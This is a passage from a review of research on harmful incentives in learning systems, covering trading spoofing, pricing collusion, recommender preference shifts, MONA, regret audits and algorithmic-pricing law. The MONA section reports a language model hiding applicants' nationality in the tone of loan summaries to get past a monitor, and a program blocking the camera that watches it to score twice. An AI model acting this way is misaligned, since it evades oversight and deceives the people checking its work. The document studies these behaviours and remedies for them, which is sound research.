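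The last column gives some reason for doubt. The guided agents still earned about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't cancel, and the order-watching traders, the usual victims of spoofing, still lost nearly 50 times as much. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that required actions unavailable to the restricted agent, or a milder form of manipulation that the recogniser had not been trained on. The score can't show which, because the agents had trained against it. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour it recognises and makes the recogniser's robustness a high priority.

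US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens, and regulators have said that merely reckless trading doesn't count. Byrd therefore suggests that spoofing by a program may not currently be a violation if its owner never wanted it to spoof.

### Market makers that didn't collude

Learning traders don't always earn collusive profits. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained several simulated market makers and found no evidence of collusion between two that each sought profit. The first earned 506 alone in the market but only 193 alongside the second, which earned 275.

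The simulation left little room for collusion, however. The agents couldn't see each other's prices, and their trades didn't affect the asset's price, which followed a random path. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of price impact is probably why their result differs from those of the pricing studies. The agents also never adapted to each other, because the first learned without the second, and the second learned against a frozen copy of the first.

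The two agents may not have competed very hard. Both offered slightly worse prices together than they had alone, and the study has no competitive benchmark to compare them with. It also included a more aggressive agent, which was rewarded for reducing its opponent's profit. That agent offered customers much better prices and earned 234 against the second market maker, while two copies of the second market maker earned 219 and 223 against each other. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the profit-seeking agents missed a price cut that would have raised their profit.

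### Memory and the sale of large holdings

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) helps explain what collusive results depend on. It simulates two traders who each have to sell 100 units over ten periods, with every sale lowering the price for both. Their combined costs are lowest if each sells ten units per period, but each has an incentive to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. By the study's formulas, competing traders sell about 19 units each in the first period and only 4 in the last. This raises each trader's costs by about 5 percent, from 13.0 to 13.7 on holdings worth 1,000, so the traders again have little to gain from cooperating.

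The researchers varied what the learning agents could observe. Agents that had to fix their whole schedule in advance learned the competitive schedule. Agents that could see the current price, the time and their remaining holdings also stayed close to that schedule, and mostly ignored the price. Redesigning their neural networks to give the price more influence made the agents use it, but still didn't reliably lower costs for both agents.

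The results changed when the agents could also remember earlier prices and their own earlier sales. In many of the ten runs, both agents then sold more slowly and paid less than competing traders would. They never reached full cooperation, even with six times as much training.

Koulouris and Campajola conclude that memory, rather than learning alongside another agent, caused the difference. This fits the trading simulation in which the index fell to zero once the programs could no longer see the previous price. But the agents with memory also had a different type of neural network, which might explain some of the change. The price also had almost no random movement, so its history showed nearly exactly what the other agent had sold. A real seller would have to pick out a rival's sales from everyone else's. The researchers didn't test how one agent responded when the other was forced to sell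 too fast, so it is unknown whether the agents would punish a rival for doing so.

One of their results shows that judging agents by costs alone can make a failure to learn the right competitive schedule look like cooperation. In a second version of the market, a trader's immediate price depended on its own sale but not on its rival's sale in the same period. Agents with fixed schedules appeared to beat the competitive result in this version, although they could not react to each other. Their schedules were in fact close to the competitive schedule for the first version of the market.

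### Warnings about market stress

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns of a more serious possibility, that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It adds that collusion or other manipulation could emerge without a model's human manager intending it or knowing about it.

One of these two warnings has much more support than the other. Programs have learned collusive restraint and spoofing in simulations, but neither the Bank nor any of the trading studies described here gives an example of a program that learned to cause a crisis. The nearest case is Byrd's unrestricted agent, which made other traders' profits much more volatile, but only as a side effect of spoofing. Some evidence points the other way. In the discussion of Dou and colleagues, Hao Yang cites Yang's own simulation of currency crises,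 in which Q-learning speculators attacked the currency less often and so avoided triggering crises. The speculators held back for the same reason as the informed traders, since attacking is the riskier choice.

The Bank of England said in April 2025 that trading firms already used established techniques such as decision trees to improve their predictions, but that autonomous AI trading models, the kind of system the warning concerns, did not appear to be in widespread use. However, according to Dou and colleagues, US regulators have approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning.

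A year later, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly. She meant systems such as generative models and agents, so her assessment has little bearing on simpler learning programs like those in the simulations. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also working with other countries' authorities to simulate when AI traders might all move in the same direction, and whether changing the traders' objectives could prevent it.

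## Removing unwanted incentives before deployment

Byrd's spoofing recogniser and the anomaly detectors that Pan and colleagues tested work only if they can recognise bad behaviour. Another approach is to change the training so that manipulation no longer raises the system's score. The system then has no incentive to learn it, even in forms that nobody would have recognised. Designers first have to work out what the system could change to raise its score.

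### Tracing the route to the reward

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem, with arrows running from causes to effects. One node stands for the system's decision, at least one stands for its reward, and the others stand for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system has that information when it chooses. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used them to work out which facts a trained system would benefit from observing or influencing.

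Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the method to a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. In words, their diagram looks like this:

Original opinions → system's model of those opinions → posts shown → clicks

Posts shown → opinions afterwards → clicks

Original opinions → opinions afterwards

If the arrows lead from the decision (the posts shown) through a variable to the reward, the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the system may be able to raise its reward by controlling that variable. The second line is such a route, so the recommender may have an incentive to change users' opinions. It can't affect their original opinions, because no arrow leads there from the posts, so it has no incentive to change them, even if different original opinions might bring more clicks.

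Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the drawing alone can do better. If there is no route, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers behind the arrows. If there is a route, at least one set of numbers would create the incentive. The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that a particular feed has one or show how strong it is. For example, users' opinions may hardly respond to posts, which the drawing wouldn't show.

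The test also does not detect side effects. If posts changed users' opinions but opinions had no effect on clicks, the diagram would contain no route from posts through opinions to clicks. The recommender would then have no incentive to change opinions, although its posts would still change them.

### Two periods of news

Some invented numbers show what such an incentive does. A feed shows one user a news item in each of two periods. Balanced news earns an average of 0.5 clicks in either period. Sensational news earns only 0.4 at first, but seeing it shifts the user's tastes, and after that it earns 0.8. A system that maximises total clicks compares:

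Balanced twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

Sensational twice: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

Showing one item of each kind gets 0.9 clicks in either order, so the system shows sensational news twice. It gets 0.1 fewer clicks in the first period but 0.3 more in the second, because the first item changes the user's tastes and makes the second click more likely.

### Rewarding only the next click

Myopic training removes the incentive to shift the user's tastes by leaving later clicks out of the reward for the current choice. In the first period, the system picks balanced news because it earns 0.5 clicks, while sensational news earns 0.4. The user's tastes don't change, so the system makes the same choice in the second period. If something else had already shifted the user's tastes, the system would still exploit that by picking sensational news, which would then earn 0.8 clicks instead of 0.5.

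Setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee that a system will act myopically, as tests by Krueger and colleagues showed. A more basic problem is that even a perfectly myopic system can shift its users. If sensational news earned 0.6 clicks at first instead of 0.4, the system would choose it immediately, and the user's tastes would change without any planning by the system. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies this kind of side effect mathematically, using a contextual bandit that treats its users' tastes as fixed even though its recommendations are changing them.

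Myopia also rules out good long-term plans, such as showing an explanatory article that few people click on but that helps them follow later stories. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover these by adding a second term to the reward:

Reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. For example, an editor could give the explanatory article extra points. The system can then learn far-sighted behaviour, but only the kind that the overseer expects to turn out well. It still gains by making an action look good to the overseer, so the method does not prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step, such as a clickbait headline.

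One of the MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to decide on loans. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their finances only 70 percent of the time, so the model had an incentive to hide the nationality in the rewritten text.

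The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities. It then used that tone to make its decision in the second step, and the tone never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

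The approval must not depend on what happens next. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. A feed that based approval on measured return visits would have the same weakness, because a user changed by the feed may return more often.

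A perfect overseer is also hard to replace. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses another of the original tasks, in which a program can score twice by blocking the camera that watches it. In the published data, the program used this trick in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. When a learned model gave the approval, Heath saw no cheating either, but the program did what it was supposed to do only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million, so the program may not have had time to learn.

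Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think current systems can do only limited harm, and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

### Scoring the user as if nothing had changed

Path-specific objectives keep a long planning horizon but leave effects that come through one particular route out of the score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples include a user's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which a trading system might break the law by manipulating.

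For each possible action, the method asks what reward would follow if the action had its normal effects on everything except the delicate part, which develops as it would have under some default action. In the news example, the user's tastes are delicate and the default leaves them unshifted:

Sensational twice: 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

Balanced twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

The system now picks balanced news, although it still optimizes for both periods. It could still plan ahead in other ways, for example by building the user's loyalty.

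A toy example in the 2022 study shows how this differs from forbidding the change. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way because, like the myopic feed, it will use a change that has already happened.

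Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, again with population-based training. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, on the view that a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, and calculated it as if interests had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines:

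- the interests that users would have developed with a random recommender
- a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step
- the interests that users started with

All three slowed the change in interests by a similar amount. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training time rose by less than 15 percent. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change later.

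The users' interests still changed. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests, and accurate ones change them faster because they repeat the same topics. The researchers had warned that this could happen, because their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear from many sides, but they give no evidence for this and say that stability is hard to prove.

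Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler version for feeds. A platform trains a separate model to predict clicks, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender then can't raise its score by changing the user, because the frozen model's predictions don't change. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommender influenced them, with each post offered on its own. If it learns from clicks late in a session, its predictions will include the effects of the earlier posts. A platform's logs also come largely from people influenced by earlier recommenders.

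A path-specific score is even harder to measure. Beyond a single step, no experiment on users can reveal it, however large. For example, a good recommendation brings a user back more often, and the score should include the clicks this adds. But coming back also exposes the user to more articles, which changes their tastes, and the score should exclude the effect of that change. To measure the score directly, a platform would have to observe the same user both coming back more often and not doing so over the same period. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions about how people would have behaved.

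### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to build that kind of simulation from a platform's own logs. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item as another list, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item. The user picks from the items on offer with a probability that depends on engagement:

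Probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x among the items on offer) × e^(β × engagement)

A higher β makes choices less random. The researchers assume this formula, but train a neural network on the logs to learn how tastes change over time. The network estimates a user's current tastes from what the feed showed them and what they chose, and training adjusts it until those estimates predict the next choice well. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add the items and the choice to the user's history, and repeat.

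They then need a way to judge the forecast. Instead of defining harmful shifts, they name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be very harmful, and measure the distance from those:

D = sum over time of (engagement with chosen items under actual tastes − engagement with the same items under safe tastes)

This is the engagement that the recommender owes to having changed the user. In the news example, with the original tastes as the safe ones, showing sensational news twice gives D = (0.4 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4. Showing balanced news twice gives 0. With a penalty of weight w on D:

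Sensational twice: 1.2 − 0.4w

Balanced twice: 1.0

Balanced news scores higher than the sensational plan when w is greater than 0.5. When w is 1, the sensational plan scores 0.8, the same as under the path-specific objective. A designer can choose a weight in between to allow a shift if it brings a large enough gain.

The study uses two safe baselines, the user's initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random recommender. Its training score adds together engagement under the actual tastes and under each baseline, with equal weights. (Subtracting a fraction of the difference between two quantities is the same as averaging them, so this is the same penalty in another form.)

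Each simulated test user had a taste represented by a point on a circle. Tastes started near 130 degrees and drifted towards those that users expected the feed to satisfy. Users in two regions of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The table shows average total engagement per user when the researchers trained recommenders directly on these users. "Long-horizon" means reinforcement learning on all future engagement.

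| Engagement with chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under actual tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random-recommender tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users would have got nothing out of the same items with their original tastes. The myopic recommender depended less on changed tastes, but they still accounted for about two thirds of its engagement. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a short horizon isn't enough to prevent this.

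The penalty kept tastes much closer to where they began, but it also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Few platforms would consider that reduction slight, as Carroll and colleagues do. The penalised systems' objective included the measures in the lower two rows, so some improvement there was to be expected. The study's plots of where users' tastes ended up are more persuasive evidence. The researchers also designed the simulated world so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be the case elsewhere.

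A real platform would have to rely on the learned user model for both training and evaluation. When the researchers did this, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14 percent, and the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. The model's estimate of the sum of the three measures was close for the penalised recommender, at 15.15 against a true value of 15.52. For the unpenalised one, it was 7.17, more than double the true value of 3.36. The model therefore greatly overrated the recommender whose problems were most important to detect. This may be because that recommender led users into situations that the logs didn't cover well.

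### Which baseline?

Both path-specific objectives and penalties depend on a claim about how the user would have changed anyway. The news example shows how much this claim can affect the scores. Suppose the designers use a baseline recommender that picks between the two kinds of news at random, with equal probability. Half of its users would see sensational news in the first period, so by the second period sensational news would earn 0.6 clicks on average. The table gives the path-specific score of each plan under the two baselines.

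| First item, second item | Actual clicks | Score with original tastes | Score with coin-flip tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced, sensational | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Sensational, balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sensational, sensational | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the coin-flip baseline, the best plan is to show balanced news first and sensational news second. The system still has no reason to give up a click in the first period to change the user. But it treats the user as half shifted when they aren't, which loses it 0.1 clicks, and it still shifts them in the second period. A penalty also becomes weaker, because the induced engagement from showing sensational news twice falls from 0.4 to 0.2. That plan remains the best until the penalty's weight reaches 0.75.

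A random recommender is a questionable substitute for no recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people closely follow the recommendations they receive, even random ones. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations also moved users, towards the opposite side of the circle from where the other recommenders moved them. The researchers would have preferred to know how tastes would change in someone who could see and take in everything available, but nobody can do that, so the data don't exist. Comparing against users' original tastes avoids this problem, but it treats every change as suspect, including the changes that come with growing up.

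### What the diagram leaves out

The path test is only reliable if the causal diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers must already know what causes what, though they add that many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system. This is much less true of the arrows that describe the user. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables as an unsolved problem, because it is unclear where one psychological variable ends and the next begins, and a platform can't observe beliefs directly.

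Data can help a little in drawing a causal graph. Cavenaghi, Stella and Zanker (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Recommender Systems*, built one for a recommender from an open dataset and prior knowledge, and found that only a few variables influenced the feedback they analysed. Their result depends partly on the prior knowledge, so another team might draw a different graph.

Leaving out an arrow is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one, because the diagram then omits an incentive that the system still has. The arrows most likely to be missed may be those outside the model. A diagram of a myopic feed would show one recommendation and one click, with no path through the user's future tastes. But if the company compares versions of its feed over several weeks, as Pinterest does, the comparison can restore that path, so the diagram should include the comparison.

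Even a correct diagram covers only changes that help the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore defines an incentive to influence people more broadly, to include some effects that would count as accidental under the path test. It argues that many real settings don't seem to be stable. For example, the most interesting article for someone with mildly extreme views might also make those views more extreme. A feed would then radicalise that person just by showing them the articles that interest them most.

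### Preferences about preferences

The same example could use opera instead of sensational news, with the user clicking on 0.4 opera clips at first and 0.8 after acquiring the taste, and everything else unchanged. Myopic training, the path-specific score with original tastes, and a penalty with a weight above 0.5 would all reject opera, as they rejected sensational news. This would poorly serve a user who had always wanted to like opera.

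Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that all three of the proposals by Everitt, Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues require knowledge of users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. People also have preferences about how they change. They may welcome a new taste they found by exploring, but resent the same taste if a company deliberately gave it to them. No causal diagram contains this information, so a platform would have to get it from users.

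One approach is to consult users. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask for their consent first, much as film classifications warn people about what they will see. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred and let them reject the ones they don't identify with. The second idea looks far more practical, since the first needs a reliable forecast of how a single item changes a person, and a feed may show hundreds of items a day.

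Meta-preferences don't fully solve the problem, because a recommender could try to change those as well. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say nobody knows how easy it would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are at least more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into limits that a system must respect while it tries to improve the user's well-being. One limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments. Another caps how much the person would regret the whole sequence of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The second limit can miss a user whom the feed has made enthusiastic about sensational news, because that user may look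 back without regret. The first might catch that case if the user's deeper values haven't changed too.

Judging a policy by every version of the person at once doesn't work well either. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, the 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions considers accepting only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always passes that test, but often few other policies would. In the news example, showing sensational news twice is worth 1.6 clicks to the shifted user and 0.8 to the original one, while balanced news is worth 1.0 to both. Someone has to decide which version of the user counts, and designers who choose a remedy based on the original tastes make that decision without asking either version.

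### From simulated users to real platforms

The 2022 experiments with path-specific objectives and with preference penalties both used simulated users. Later work has moved parts of these methods closer to practice. MONA's tests used a commercial language model, but on tasks the researchers had invented. Cavenaghi and colleagues used real data for their causal graph but didn't use the graph to control a recommender.

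The sleep-reminder experiment on a live platform suggests a difficulty for all forecasts made before deployment, though it didn't test any of these remedies. If Luo and colleagues are right that the reminders retrained the recommender, a forecast that modelled how users change but assumed the recommender would not be retrained would have missed this effect. The user model in the penalty study can represent a recommender that responds to a user's history, but not one that engineers keep retraining on all users' histories.

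Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed mathematical models of how recommenders and their users affect each other in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. Most of that research is about predicting or controlling the effects on society. They found much less on monitoring the interaction once a system is running, which is how a platform would learn whether its baseline, diagram or model of the user had been wrong.

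## Auditing and limiting systems in operation

An auditor often can't inspect a running system's code or see how the market would have behaved without it, but can examine a log of the system's actions and their results. From a pricing program's log, an auditor may be able to tell whether its prices were competitive. Trading regulators rely more on testing and fixed limits. Under the EU's rules, large online platforms first assess their own risks, and outside auditors then check those assessments.

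### The regret audit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a regulator could run on a seller's pricing log. The test measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned with the best alternative rule applied to the same history. A seller that responds well to its market has almost no regret, while one that keeps its price high because its rival does the same has some, since undercutting would have earned more in those rounds.

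The log must record, for each round, the probability the program gave to each price, the price it drew and the amount it sold. The auditor doesn't need the source code, the rival's prices or a copy of the program, which the re-matching test of trained pricing programs would require.

When a program chooses prices at random, an auditor can use the log to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. Suppose the program charges 0.50 in a random 2 percent of rounds and sells an average of 0.44 units in them. The auditor divides that average by 0.02, which gives 22, and counts the other rounds as zero. The average over all rounds is then 0.44, an estimate of what the seller would have sold per round by charging 0.50 throughout.

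The auditor next takes each price the seller used and finds the replacement price that would have earned the most in the same rounds. The calibrated regret is the total extra amount these replacements would have earned, divided by the number of rounds.

Comparing the seller with the best single price would be simpler but too lenient. In one example, a seller can tell which customers won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned the seller more, but replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

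### A small worked case

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports a test of the audit on two simulated Q-learning programs that set prices for competing sellers. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20, and each customer valued each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. With prices in steps of 0.05, the most profitable competitive outcome was a price of 0.50 for the first seller and 0.55 for the second. The programs usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65.

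The table shows what the first seller would earn per customer at different prices while its rival charges 0.65.

| First seller's price | Sales | Profit at a cost of 0.10 | Profit at a cost of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

A seller that has a true cost of 0.10 and always charges 0.60 has a regret of 0.1755 − 0.1694 = 0.0061. Its regret would be zero if its cost were 0.30, because 0.60 would then be its best price.

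The regulator may not know the seller's cost, so the audit estimates regret for a range of plausible costs and uses the one most favourable to the seller. In the simulation where prices varied, the estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the regulator knows that its cost is close to 0.10, but passes if the regulator can't rule out 0.30. The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and note that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs that sellers enter.

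### What a pass and a failure mean

A seller passes if its prices were close to its best response for at least one plausible cost. It fails if they weren't, or if the log contains too little information to tell. Failing doesn't prove collusion, because a badly designed program can fail too. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good pricing algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking seller has little reason to use a bad one.

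The audit could avoid the dispute over why the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues keep prices high. Either program could earn more in a given round by undercutting the usual price of about 1.775, so both have substantial regret whether they have learned to punish undercutting or have stopped experimenting. But the regulator would need a fairly good idea of a seller's cost, because under the study's demand formula, 1.775 would be the seller's best price if its cost were about 1.35 instead of 1.

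The original audit required a program to try every price regularly. The 2025 version allows untried prices, but the auditor makes the pessimistic assumption that the seller would have sold as much at each one as at the next lower price it did try. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. A shop can therefore skip 3.00 in favour of 2.99 at little risk, but one that never tests low prices will probably fail the audit.

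The amount of data is a serious obstacle. The formal guarantee requires at least this many rounds:

2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × P ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, P the highest price, α the accepted chance of error, r the target regret and π the lowest probability with which the program tries any price. Sellers with regret below r should pass, and those above 2r should fail. For the simulation's 19 prices, a highest price of 0.95, a 5 percent chance of error and a target regret of 0.003, the formula gives about 7 trillion rounds if the program tries each price at least 1 percent of the time. The simulation had a million rounds.

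This is a worst-case bound, and a better test might need far less data. But the proposed audit adds a margin of error derived from the same mathematics, so a seller with a short log fails even if its prices were competitive. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. The simulation figures above leave out the margin of error.

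### Information that learning creates

Some proposed rules would require pricing algorithms to be independent or forbid them from exchanging information. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that these requirements are incompatible with good learning, because algorithms that learn alongside each other create useful information just by adapting.

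A simplified version of their proof uses 100 rounds. The learner has three actions, whose payoffs change halfway through:

| Action | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1/2 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | +1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

A learner with no calibrated regret at any point has to play the first action for the first 50 rounds, which earns 25. It can continue for at most 25 more rounds, because beyond that it would have earned more by playing the third action every time it played the first. It must then play the second action for at least 25 rounds. Its total is at least 25 − 25 + 25 = 25, while no single action earns more than 0 over the 100 rounds.

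The learner does better than every fixed action because its choices track the change in payoffs. If a rival caused that change, the learner's choices carry information about the rival, although neither sent a message. The full proof replaces the scheduled change with a second learner that adapts gradually. It shows that such games exist, but they are worst cases and may not resemble ordinary price competition.

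The argument is a reason not to ban all implicit communication, but it doesn't undermine the regret audit, which doesn't require prices to be independent. For example, two hotels in a business district may both charge more on weekdays because both know demand is higher then. Their prices move together, but neither hotel has regret if each price is a good response to demand and to the other hotel's price.

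The audit allows some coordination that a stricter test would not. If every seller has zero calibrated regret, the market is in a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibria include the usual competitive outcomes but can also include others, which in some markets could be worse for customers. This problem does not arise in the worked case, because the correlated equilibrium with the highest profits is the competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55.

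### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, is "not in itself unlawful" in the United States, according to a 1993 Supreme Court decision quoted by Hartline, Long and Zhang. They also quote Judge Stephen Breyer, who wrote in 1988 that such pricing isn't desirable but that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. Although a court can order competitors to stop agreeing on prices, it can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

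Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar prices aren't enough without further evidence suggesting that the firms didn't set them independently. Two firms that separately installed learning programs may leave no such evidence, even if the programs' strategy would have been illegal had the firms announced it to each other. Banning prices that fail the regret audit would therefore probably require new legislation.

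When competitors use the same pricing software, a court has more evidence to consider. The competitors sign contracts with the same supplier, may send it confidential data, and receive recommendations from the same program. A plaintiff can argue that this arrangement is itself an agreement, even if the program follows fixed rules and does not learn.

### The RealPage cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. ProPublica, which had investigated the software two years earlier, reports that the department also sued six large landlords.

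The federal government and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the settlement prohibits RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage also agreed to stop surveying landlords for such information, to remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. According to TechYes, the algorithm may use landlords' data only when the data is at least 12 months old.

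A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with the landlord Greystar on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), but WSOC-TV reported at the time that the state's own case was still active. In June, another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

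None of these settlements decides whether the software broke the law or raised rents. RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents lower, and The Real Deal (2025) quotes the company as saying the settlement will "bless" the legality of its product changes. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords that they can mostly carry on as usual. The limit on the data's age should stop the software from reacting to confidential data on a competitor's latest rent, but a model could still learn from older data how landlords usually respond to one another.

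### California and New York

Both states passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It applies across industries and makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage.

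New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects information from several landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. Both the software's supplier and landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on its recommendations can be liable.

Neither law bans pricing algorithms completely, although Hartline, Wang and Zhang list both among remedies that do. A seller can still train its own program on its own sales under either law. The programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated, each learning separately, would probably fall outside both. California's law also would not automatically forbid two petrol stations from buying the same pricing software, because a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

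The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2025, was still a proposal when Hartline, Wang and Zhang discussed it in July 2026.

### EU controls on trading programs

The EU regulates automated trading mainly through the directive MiFID II and the technical standards in RTS 6. Before releasing a trading algorithm, and again after any material change, a firm must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. The firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

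While the algorithm runs, the firm has to block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume. It also has to limit how many messages it sends to the exchange and how often a strategy can repeat without a person stepping in. The firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Each year, the firm assesses its own compliance, and senior management approves the result.

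In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise these rules (ESMA, 2026). ESMA expects firms to prevent traders from overriding hard limits, and to apply volume and value limits to the whole order as well as to its parts, so that traders can't get around a limit by splitting an order. A firm also remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others.

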